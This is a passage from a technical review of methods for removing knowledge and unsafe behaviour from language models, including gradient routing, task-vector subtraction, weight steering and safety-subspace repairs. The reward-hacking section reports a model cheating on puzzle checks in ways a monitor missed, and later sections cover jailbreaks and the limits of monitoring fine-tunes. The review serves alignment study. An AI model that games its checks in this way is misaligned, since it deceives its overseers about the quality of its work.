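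*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a general way of doing this. The gradient g measures how the model's error on an example changes as a weight w changes. An ordinary training step reduces the error by replacing w with w − ηg, where η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing multiplies some gradients by a mask m, which depends on the example. Setting m = 1 leaves a gradient unchanged, while m = 0 prevents the example from changing any weights through that gradient.

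Cloud and colleagues applied the masks to activations. Their code replaces an activation a by

ma + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient back through it. The sum is always a, so the model's output doesn't change. Only the gradient flowing back is multiplied by m.

They used this to remove a subject from a small model of 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers and trained the whole model from scratch. During this training, they reduced or reversed the learning of the original neurons in those layers on selected words from the unwanted stories. They then deleted the extra neurons and trained the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage from the deletion.

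When every unwanted story had a label, leaving those stories out of the training data produced the model most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, routing worked better than leaving stories out, but it made the model worse at the other stories, roughly in proportion to the amount of data routed.

Deletion was less precise in a model of 700 million weights. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than the targeted knowledge. After 32 steps of training on ordinary text, followed by retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 higher on the biology texts but only 0.03 higher on web text. Deletion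 did remove some of what the model had learned about hazardous biology, but the lasting effect was modest and became selective only after the training on ordinary text.

### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method to mask the gradients of weights rather than activations. Blocking a gradient at an activation distorts what earlier layers learn and still lets unwanted data change some of the weights the developer means to keep. The new version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), computes all the gradients normally, then sets some to zero just before updating the weights.

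Their main experiment trained a model of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. What happened in training depended on the article:

- For an article labelled as biology, the whole model made the prediction, but only the biology weights changed.
- For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the biology weights off, so the rest of the model learned to manage without them.
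- For all remaining articles, the whole model ran and every weight could change.

After training, Shilov and colleagues set the biology weights to zero. To interpret the resulting losses, they calculated how much computing an ordinary model would have needed to reach each one. For biology, it would have needed about 1 per cent of the full amount, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for models trained on filtered data. For general subjects such as history and culture, it would have needed about 95 per cent, so the method was equivalent to giving up around a twentieth of the training computation. Filtering avoided this reduction because it used the same amount of computing on more text about other subjects.

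SGTM reduced performance more in subjects close to biology. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 62 per cent of the computing. The equivalent figure was 93 per cent for a model trained without biology articles, and 33 per cent for one trained without articles on the neighbouring subjects as well.

The relearning test worked like the one for adapters, with the filtered models serving as the clean base. Shilov and colleagues retrained all of each model's weights on a mixture of biology and other text, and counted the steps until it knew as much biology as a model trained on everything. The SGTM model took 350 steps. The filtered models took 325 and 350, depending on how strict the filter was. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal representations of a subject,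 took only 50.

Unlike the projected adapter, the model without its biology weights had no visible head start in relearning biology over models that had seen little of it. This was probably not because it was a worse model overall, since it still took about as long as the less strictly filtered model when both filtered models had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge as it had. However, its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that deleting the weights removed some of the knowledge only shallowly.

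### When some of the data has no label

Labels are never complete, but much of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text seems to end up in the weights designated for deletion anyway, rather than in the weights that stay. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the labelled examples have built useful features in the designated weights, those features also help predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error to correct, so training is less likely to build the same features in other weights.

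Absorption requires the designated weights to be active on the unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues compared routing with a design that sends each story through only one of two modules, "forget" or "retain". The retain module learned from the unlabelled forest stories sent through it, so deleting the forget module was useless unless every story had a label.

Shilov and colleagues measured the leak in a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the part to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leak was about 0.7 per cent. The leak stayed below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Filtering has a leak of 100 per cent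 by this definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. However, Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English, and it's unclear whether the leak would keep shrinking in models thousands of times larger.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer to repairing a safety problem than forgetting Spanish does. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, they routed reward hacking, which means getting the reward in training by cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles and return both an answer and the test that checked it. The model could cheat by returning a test that always passes, dropping one of the rules from the test, or swapping in an easier puzzle. An automatic monitor caught only the first kind of cheating.

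Ward and colleagues gave the model two adapters, which are sets of added weights. Training on attempts that the monitor flagged changed only the "forget" adapter, while training on the rest changed both. They also trained the "retain" adapter alone on programming problems where the model could not cheat. With both adapters attached, the model cheated on up to 38 per cent of attempts. After they deleted the forget adapter, the model almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

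In the control, they trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted the same one. The model still cheated about 22 per cent of the time because the remaining adapter had learned to cheat too. Punishing flagged attempts instead of routing them stopped the first kind of cheating, but the model then dropped the rule from the test on about 26 per cent of attempts. With routing, the unflagged kinds never became established in training, so this experiment can't show whether deletion would have removed them. In six toy tasks with a much smaller model, routing suppressed forms of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect.

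All of this has to be in place before the model learns the problem. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied SGTM's masking rule to a finished model with new modules added for hazardous knowledge. After those modules were deleted, the model still scored 68.4 per cent on a test of that knowledge. The masking had kept new knowledge out of the original weights but had not removed what they already contained.

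## Can a problem be subtracted with a vector learned in a separate fine-tune?

Deleting an adapter requires having it as a separate file, and routing harmful learning into removable weights requires planning ahead. A repairer who can do neither can still try to reproduce the problem. They train a copy of a model to misbehave on purpose, record how its weights moved, and push the damaged model the opposite way. If θ stands for the damaged model's weights and τ for the task vector from the deliberate run, the repaired weights are

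θ − λτ

where λ sets the strength. Researchers call this operation negation.

Negation, which subtracts a vector τ from the model's weights, is a good test of whether a repair has to match the weight change δ made by the harmful training, because τ comes from a different training run. Subtracting τ undoes δ only to the extent that the two runs changed the weights in the same way.

### How much an imperfect match removes

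The usual measure of likeness is the cosine, which is the dot product of τ and δ divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose a model has only two weights. The harmful training moved them by δ = (10, 0) and the deliberate run by τ = (6, 8), so both vectors have length 10 and their cosine is 0.6. After the subtraction, the weights differ from their original values by

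(10 − 6λ, −8λ)

With λ = 1 this is (4, −8). The subtraction removes 60 per cent of the damage to the first weight but moves the second weight, which was undamaged, 8 away from its original value. The total distance from the original model falls only from 10 to 8.9. The best choice, λ = 0.6, leaves (6.4, −4.8), a distance of 8. Removing all the damage to the first weight takes λ = 1.67, which leaves (0, −13.3), further from the original than the damaged model was.

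The best λ leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the distance, where c is the cosine between the two vectors. That is 44 per cent when the cosine is 0.9 and 99.5 per cent when it is 0.1.

The effect on behaviour depends on how the model uses the two weights. If the first weight controls refusal and the model hardly uses the second, λ = 1.67 works very well as a repair, but if the second weight is essential for arithmetic, the same edit badly damages the model's arithmetic. Ilharco and colleagues therefore choose λ by testing the edited model on held-out data.

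### Subtracting toxicity

The reduction in GPT-2 Large's toxic outputs was already a case of two separate runs. The model had picked up its toxicity in pre-training, while τ came from a later fine-tune on online comments with toxicity scores above 0.8. Ilharco and colleagues compared the subtraction with several alternatives, using 1,000 outputs from each model:

| Change to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
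|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | above 10¹⁰ |

The random vector had no effect, so the direction of τ matters, not just its size. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible, removed toxicity by destroying the model's ability to write anything. Fine-tuning on polite comments worked, but not as well as subtraction.

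A similar experiment on image classifiers gives some idea of where the side effects come from. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut its accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent, averaged over eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, fell from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. Random vectors of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9 per cent, but left accuracy on the target tasks at 60.9 per cent. The drop on ImageNet was therefore about what any change of that size would have caused.

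*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have since tried to subtract untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination in the same way.

### Adding a safety vector

A more direct test of repair starts with a model that has lost its safety in a fine-tune. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models Are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a method for this case called RESTA (restoring safety through task arithmetic). They assume that the fine-tuned weights have the form

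aligned model + t − λs

where t is the useful change, s is a safety vector and λ is how much safety the fine-tune cost. Adding γs leaves a loss of (λ − γ)s, which is zero if γ equals λ.

Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained s by fine-tuning the aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers and subtracting the resulting weights from the aligned ones. The more obvious method, subtracting the model before safety training from the model after it, would usually capture helpfulness as well, because that training usually teaches both. Adding their s is the same as subtracting a harmful task vector, so RESTA is a form of negation.

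The models to be repaired had never seen those 100 examples. They had trained on ordinary instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English, on code, or on school maths, and had become less safe as a side effect. With γ fixed at 0.5 throughout, the average share of unsafe answers on three outside tests fell from 18.6 to 5.1 per cent for models with LoRA adapters, and from 9.2 to 1.5 per cent after full fine-tuning. The adapter figure includes an extra step that sets a random 30 per cent of the fine-tune's weight changes to zero and scales up the rest. Performance on the useful tasks dropped by about 2.4 per cent with adapters and 0.5 per cent with full fine-tuning.

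This is fairly strong evidence that a repair can come from a different run on quite different data, but weaker evidence that the safety vector undoes the original damage. On one of the three tests, 0.65 per cent of the repaired, fully fine-tuned models' answers were unsafe, compared with 1.51 per cent for Llama-2 before any fine-tuning. That suggests the vector makes models more cautious whether or not fine-tuning had made them less so. The performance tests covered reasoning, code and maths, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started refusing harmless questions.

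The repair also worked better in some languages than in others. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked the Chinese and English fine-tunes the same kinds of harmful questions in three languages. For the versions with adapters, the safety vector reversed about 63 per cent of the rise in unsafe answers in English, 60 per cent in Vietnamese and 44 per cent in Chinese.

### Contrastive weight steering

A deliberate fine-tune teaches more than the behaviour it is meant to capture. A model trained on harmful answers also learns their length, format and subject matter, and τ includes all of this. In November 2025, Fierro and Roger proposed cancelling these unintended effects with a second fine-tune, a method they call contrastive weight steering.

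They begin by giving a model simple questions along with an instruction to show some trait, such as flattering the user, and collect the answers. They repeat this with an instruction to show the opposite trait. After removing the instructions, they fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA, and compute

w = θ₊ − θ₋

where θ₊ is the copy with the trait and θ₋ is the copy with its opposite. If the first run moves two weights by (3, 5) and the second moves them by (−3, 5), then w is (6, 0). The shared change of 5 has disappeared. Adding a multiple of w to a model strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. This also works on models that someone has since fine-tuned from the same starting point.

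Fierro and Roger compared this kind of weight steering with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), their test questions differed more from the training questions than in earlier studies. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the substance of an answer and not only its tone. One possible reason is that an activation vector is the same for every input, while a change Δ in a weight matrix adds Δx, which depends on the input x.

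They also tested weight steering as a repair for a model trained on greatest common divisor problems in which the user's suggested answer was always right. In the test, the user was always wrong, so a model that had learned to agree would fail. Weight steering again reduced the problem more than activation steering did.

In another test, Fierro and Roger trained a model to answer school maths problems without ever refusing, then gave it harmful requests written in the style of maths problems. They had only a narrow set of extremely harmful questions to use for restoring refusal. Weight steering with these questions restored it, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the maths training also generalised surprisingly well, so someone who controls the training may not need the vector.

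The misalignment experiments used a vector for "evil" behaviour. Its effect carried over to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically better than the effect of activation steering did. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, activation steering also led to more final answers that disagreed with the reasoning.

These comparisons include only one kind of activation steering, and the checks for side effects were narrow multiple-choice tests. However, Fierro and Roger made little effort to optimise their method, so it may perform better than these results show.

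### Recognising a fine-tune by its direction

The same vector can help detect a problem. An auditor can compute the task vector of a suspicious fine-tune and take its cosine similarity with the "evil" vector. Fierro and Roger did this for fine-tunes on data known to cause emergent misalignment and for harmless controls. The cosine similarity separated the two groups with a few exceptions, and this didn't require finding a prompt on which the model misbehaved.

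Separate runs that teach similar bad behaviour move the weights in detectably similar directions, but the similarity may be far too small for subtraction to restore the original weights. Two random directions among a million weights typically have a cosine of around 0.001. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be easy to detect, yet even the best possible subtraction would leave 99 per cent of the squared distance to the original weights.

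This kind of monitoring also depends on knowing what to look for. A vector built from behaviour that people recognise as evil may miss subtler misalignment. It would also miss bad behaviour that a model reasons its way to at runtime, if training hadn't put anything like it in the weights.

### When theory expects subtraction to work

Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, and suggested that this is why combining them causes little interference. The largest cosine similarities were between vectors for related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers.

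Perpendicular weight changes can still affect the same outputs, however, so a stricter condition has to refer to what the model does. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues formulated one in 2023 and called it weight disentanglement. As Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, restate it, a model with starting weights θ₀ is disentangled if its output on any input x splits into separate parts:

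f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + … + g₀(x)

Each g depends on only one task vector and is zero for inputs outside that task. The remaining term, g₀, covers inputs that belong to none of the tasks. If the condition holds, subtracting the vector for toxic comments can't change the model's answers to maths problems, because the g for toxicity is zero for those inputs.

When τ is small, adding it to the weights changes the output on an input x by about the dot product of τ with the output's gradient at x, which lists how sensitive the output is to each weight. Interference is therefore low when τ is nearly perpendicular to the gradients at all the inputs whose outputs the repairer wants to keep.

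The training method used in the deliberate run may therefore matter. Sasaki and Sato compared ordinary fine-tuning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The two answers often share many words, whose gradients largely cancel, so DPO's gradients are close to zero for over 90 per cent of weights. On GPT-2, their measure of interference between tasks was 11 to 35 times lower with DPO. That measure also falls when the gradients are smaller overall, so the factor probably overstates the benefit. The overall size of the gradients doesn't affect the overlap between the 1 per cent of weights most active in each task, which was 49 to 68 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 11 to 25 per cent with DPO. Sasaki and Sato tested only adding task vectors, so it remains a guess that a harmful vector learned from pairs could be subtracted with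 less interference with other tasks.

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each task sorts inputs into two classes by a characteristic pattern, and α is the dot product of two tasks' patterns. When α is zero, the tasks are unrelated, and subtracting one task's vector leaves the other nearly intact as long as λ isn't too large. Subtraction also works when α is negative, meaning the tasks contradict each other. When α is positive, the tasks support each other, and forgetting one while keeping the other becomes harder as α grows.

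One experiment used coloured handwritten digits, where the model had to tell odd from even and could use colour as a clue. When the tasks were unrelated, the best subtraction reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 50.3 per cent, which is chance level, and left accuracy on the other at 95.0 per cent. When the tasks were closely aligned, no value of the scaling factor λ removed the unwanted task and kept the other.

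Li and colleagues' language experiment is closer to a real repair. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. In a separate run, they fine-tuned the original model on the first Harry Potter book alone, then subtracted the resulting vector from the model trained on all three books. The score for reproducing the first Harry Potter book fell by 37 per cent, the score for the second by 35 per cent, and the score for *Pride and Prejudice* by 15 per cent.

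RESTA depends on this spillover, since a vector learned from 100 harmful questions has to work on kinds of harm that those questions don't cover. But the theory gives no reason to expect the spillover to stop at harmful behaviour. Subtracting a vector learned from instructions for making poisons could also weaken the model's ability to help with legitimate chemistry, if the two are closely enough related.

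An approximate vector can also work. Li and colleagues repeated the book experiment with a rank-32 LoRA vector, and the first book's score still fell by 36 per cent, with somewhat less damage to the second (24 per cent). Zeng and colleagues compress a large collection of task vectors into a smaller set, then use that set to rebuild an approximate version of any vector they want to subtract. Their bound on the resulting error depends on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original, as the two-weight example suggests.

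### What subtraction leaves behind

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, found plain negation inadequate for removing harmful knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on harmful questions and answers, then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of harmful answers fell only from 57 to 35 per cent, and from 55 to 39 per cent on questions that weren't in the training data. The model also became much less fluent, with perplexity on normal prompts rising from 19.8 to 72.2. The two other models they tested lost far less fluency but also kept a large part of their harmful behaviour.

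Their explanation is that one narrow fine-tune captures too little of what the model has learned. The method they propose, SKU, makes the deliberately bad fine-tune worse in two more ways before subtracting τ. It trains the model to give harmful answers that don't match the question, which widens the range of harmful material in τ. It also trains the model to depart from its original answers on normal prompts, so that subtracting τ pushes those answers back toward the originals.

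With both additions, harmful answers fell to 3 per cent and perplexity on normal prompts was 24.9. The mismatched answers accounted for most of the improvement, since without them the harmful rate was 28.5 per cent. However, low perplexity only means that the text is fluent, and SKU changed the model's answers to normal questions a great deal. On a measure of similarity to the original model's answers, SKU scored −1.21, hardly better than plain negation at −1.34 and far below the original's 0.85.

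The results may differ from RESTA's because the problems had different origins. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the harmful knowledge came from pre-training on a very large amount of text, so it isn't surprising that a short fine-tune didn't capture all of it. RESTA only had to make up for a recent loss of refusal. The models and tests also differ, so this explanation is only plausible.

### Separating the harmful part of a vector

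If τ contains both the target and things that other tasks need, a natural remedy is to separate the two before subtracting. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing the harmful fine-tune with harmless fine-tunes of the same model.

For each weight matrix, let P₁ project onto the column space of the toxic update and P₂ onto that of a harmless one. Both projections leave a direction unchanged if it lies in both spaces, so it is an eigenvector of P₁P₂ with eigenvalue 1, while a direction in only one of the spaces shrinks. Real fine-tunes never align perfectly, so Damirchi and colleagues count a direction as shared if its eigenvalue is above 0.85, meaning an angle of less than about 23 degrees. They then subtract from the toxic update its projection onto the shared directions, which leaves the part unique to that update.

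For example, suppose the toxic update can change outputs along the first and second axes, and a harmless update can change them along the first and third. A toxic change of (3, 4, 0) then splits into a part along the shared first axis, (3, 0, 0), and a part unique to the toxic update, (0, 4, 0). The repair subtracts only the unique part.

Damirchi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B, using harmless fine-tunes on subjects such as physics and Roman history. They compared it with plain negation and with Model Surgery, an earlier method that uses the model's activations to pick out which rows of its weight matrices to edit. Lower toxicity scores are better:

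| Repair | ToxiGen toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity | Average on general tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxic vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 or 34.7 |
| Model Surgery | 39.9 | 5.2 | 34.9 |

The two averages for the unique part are for vectors from two different toxic datasets. Subtracting only the unique part removed much more toxicity than subtracting the whole vector, because without the shared part, a repairer can turn up λ further before general ability suffers. The separation improved when there were more harmless fine-tunes to compare against, and general performance fell fastest when there were only two. Model Surgery achieved similar results without any decomposition, so separating the vector isn't the only way to reduce the side effects.

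Decomposition assumes that whatever a harmful fine-tune shares with harmless ones is worth keeping. This assumption is reasonable for toxicity but riskier when a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, because harmless fine-tunes can also cause that. If both kinds of fine-tune weaken refusal along the same directions, the method would treat those directions as shared and leave them out of the repair.

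## Is there one safety subspace in which repairs belong?

Subtracting a harmful vector requires knowing roughly what the fine-tune taught. A repairer would need to know much less if a model's safe behaviour depended on a small set of weight directions that stayed the same whatever the fine-tune did. Researchers call such a set a safety subspace. A repair made there should always work, and it should leave useful skills intact if nothing else in the model used those directions.

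The hypothesis that repairs belong in one safety subspace combines three claims. A small set of directions must be enough for a repair, stay the same from one fine-tune to the next, and be specific to safety. Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu and colleagues introduced Safe LoRA in 2024, and several later methods build on it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, describe it as a correction to a finished adapter that needs no data and no training. It treats each adapted matrix separately:

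1. Subtract the weights of the pre-trained model, which has only learned to predict text, from those of the aligned chat model. This gives a safety vector V for the matrix.
2. Use V to define a projection P onto a subspace.
3. Measure how similar the adapter's update BA is to its projection PBA.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold, replace BA with PBA. Otherwise leave BA alone.

Suppose the subspace is the first axis, the similarity is a cosine and the threshold is 0.5. The update (3, 4) projects to (3, 0), and the cosine between the two is 3/5 = 0.6, so the update stays as it is. The update (1, 4) has a cosine of about 0.24 with its projection, so it becomes (1, 0). A threshold of 0.5 means projecting an update when less than a quarter of its squared length lies in the subspace.

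Safe LoRA therefore keeps the part of an update that lies inside the safety subspace and discards the rest. This can preserve changes that undo alignment. For example, an update of exactly −V would return the model to its unaligned state, but an exact projection would leave that update unchanged because it lies entirely inside the subspace that V defines. The method can only help if most of the harm comes from changes in other directions.

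Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmless fine-tunes of four Llama and Qwen models, using questions with checkable answers, with mixed results. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on school maths, the most accurate version with Safe LoRA gave harmful answers to 3.2 per cent of safety questions, down from 6.9 per cent without it, and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. The safest version reduced harmful answers to 2.5 per cent, but maths accuracy fell from 68.5 to 49.7 per cent. For Qwen-3-8B trained on science questions, Safe LoRA made both safety and accuracy worse.

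Some of the apparent safety gains may also come from a change in answer format. Models trained to answer with a single letter often did the same when asked a harmful question, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. A repair that gets a model to answer in full sentences again can therefore improve its safety score without making it safer.

### Shrinking instead of deleting

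Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, keep the idea of a subspace derived from V but replace the all-or-nothing projection with gradual shrinkage. They use two projections, P_L onto V's main output directions and P_R onto its main input directions, keeping enough directions on each side to account for 95 per cent of V's squared size. Writing ΔW for the adapter's update BA, they split it into four parts:

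- P_L ΔW P_R, which lies inside the subspace on both sides
- P_L ΔW (I − P_R), inside on the output side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW P_R, inside on the input side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW (I − P_R), outside on both sides

The part inside on both sides stays unchanged. To find the new value X of any other part D, they minimise

½‖X − D‖² + ½λ‖X‖²

where the first term penalises changing the adapter and the second penalises keeping the suspect part. Setting the derivative to zero gives X = D/(1 + λ). The penalty λ is the squared size of D divided by the squared size of the inside part plus 5 per cent of the squared size of the whole update. Each part therefore shrinks more if it is large compared with the part that the method trusts.

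For example, suppose the first part has a squared size of 15 and the three suspect parts have squared sizes of 60, 20 and 5. The denominator is 15 + 5 = 20, so the suspect parts have penalties of 3, 1 and 0.25 and shrink to 25, 50 and 80 per cent of their original length. Even a part that contains the entire update keeps 1/21 of its length, or about 5 per cent. A final step replaces the result with the closest matrix of the adapter's original rank, so it still fits in the same file.

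Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions mixed with 1,000 unsafe answers, then repaired them:

| Model and repair | Attack success (%) | Instruction-following score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B before fine-tuning | 2.69 | 73.57 |
| Adapter, no repair | 60.58 | 82.96 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 |
| RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 |
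| Gemma-3-4B before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 76.50 |
| Adapter, no repair | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| RESTA | 6.54 | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.35 | 85.78 |

Safe LoRA had no effect on Llama but worked well on Gemma at the same threshold. CSULoRA worked on both and kept most of what the adapter had learned. But it also shrinks the adapter, so showing that the choice of subspace matters would require a comparison in which the whole adapter shrinks by the same amount. The safety measure was also crude, since it searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and didn't check whether the other answers were harmful.

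The success didn't carry over to an outside test. When Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) ran CSULoRA on adapters for eight professional fields in *You Snooze, You Lose*, average attack success fell only from 54.1 to 43.6 per cent. Their adapters, models and judges all differed from those in CSULoRA's own tests. One possible reason for the weaker result is that CSULoRA's own tests mixed in a small, distinct set of unsafe examples, whereas these adapters had learned only their field and lost safety as a side effect. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues themselves call the subspace only a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with directions unrelated to safety.

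### Filtering the safety vector

Instead of filtering the suspect adapter, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, filter the repair. They obtain a safety vector δ in the same way as RESTA, but from 500 harmful questions. Adding all of δ to a damaged model tends to harm its other abilities, so they add only the part in a safety subspace:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + αPδ

They compute P from activations. They run 128 harmful questions with safe refusals through the aligned model and collect the outputs of each weight matrix. A singular value decomposition then finds the perpendicular directions along which those outputs vary, and a number σ measures how much they vary along each one. P projects onto the directions with the largest σ.

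To decide how many directions to keep, they give direction i the share pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσ² and calculate the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. They then keep the fewest leading directions whose terms add up to more than a chosen fraction of the entropy. For example, if the shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, the terms in base 2 are 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.375. The first two directions account for 75 per cent of the variation but only 57 per cent of the entropy, so a threshold of 50 per cent keeps two directions and a threshold of 90 per cent keeps all four.

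The filtered vector did much better than the whole one on Llama-3.1-8B. In this table, refusal is the share of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, that the model declined:

| Fine-tune | Task score: none / RESTA / LSSF | Refusal: none / RESTA / LSSF |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, adapter | 0.86 / 0.69 / 0.85 | 0.04 / 0.51 / 1.00 |
| Question topics, adapter | 0.63 / 0.25 / 0.64 | 0.04 / 0.33 / 1.00 |
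| Medical answers, full fine-tune | 0.44 / 0.18 / 0.42 | 0.11 / 0.91 / 0.99 |

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RESTA, because Zhou and colleagues added its vector at full strength, while Bhardwaj and colleagues used half. Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues is more informative about the subspace. They trained the same Llama model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Full fine-tuning raised the share of safe answers to one set of jailbreaks from 0.81 to 0.92, but lowered the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the filtered part of the update to the original model, the share of safe answers was also 0.92, and the reasoning score was 68.5.

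So in this case, most of the damage to reasoning could be separated from the gain in safety. Zhou and colleagues go further and conclude that the subspace stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. They infer this from behaviour and don't compare the subspace before and after fine-tuning. The leading directions of a layer's output on refusals presumably also include some that the layer needs for any text, such as directions for grammar. The subspace also isn't always small. In one layer, the share of directions kept differed by more than 30 percentage points between two attention matrices, so it was over 30 per cent for at least one of them.

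### Evidence that the subspace isn't special to safety

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the hypothesis directly on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They took candidate subspaces from the leading singular directions of the change from the pre-trained to the aligned model, and of the change from fine-tuning the pre-trained model on safe answers only. As controls, they used random directions and randomly chosen directions from the same update.

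In the first of four experiments, they fine-tuned each aligned model on either maths or harmful answers, then kept only the part of the new update inside the candidate subspace. The share of the update's squared size that survived was

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

It grew steadily with the number of directions and was about the same for maths, harmful answers and random subspaces. Harmful training therefore did not affect the supposed safety directions more than random ones.

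Those directions did affect behaviour more strongly. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions, either the leading ones from alignment or random ones. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Harmfulness: aligned / leading / random / whole update | Maths accuracy: aligned / leading / random / whole update |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.80 / 3.29 / 3.05 / 4.07 | 0.13 / 0.21 / 0.17 / 0.36 |
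| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.55 / 1.80 / 1.65 / 2.09 | 0.47 / 0.53 / 0.50 / 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.47 / 1.71 / 1.50 / 2.16 | 0.61 / 0.64 / 0.63 / 0.72 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.74 / 2.34 / 1.91 / 3.41 | 0.20 / 0.24 / 0.23 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.30 / 1.56 / 1.40 / 2.12 | 0.74 / 0.74 / 0.75 / 0.81 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, whether good or bad. That fits the two smallest models well. In the two 7-billion-weight models, however, the leading directions carried clearly more of the harm than random ones did, but little or no more of the maths. These differences are small and measured on coarse scales, so they don't establish a safety subspace, but some directions may still matter more for safety than for maths.

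The second experiment came closer to a repair. The training data was 80 per cent maths and 20 per cent harmful answers, and Ponkshe and colleagues removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. If that part had carried the harm, harmfulness should have fallen faster than maths ability. Instead, the two fell together. Removing the leading directions cost more maths than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. (A table of results labels the operation as keeping the subspace instead of removing it, which makes the individual figures hard to interpret.)

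The third experiment looked for any shared subspace, not only the candidates. It took the leading directions of two updates, as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, and measured their overlap as

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. In a 10-dimensional space, two random planes would have an overlap of 0.2 on average. The measure ignores signs, so an update and its exact reversal overlap completely.

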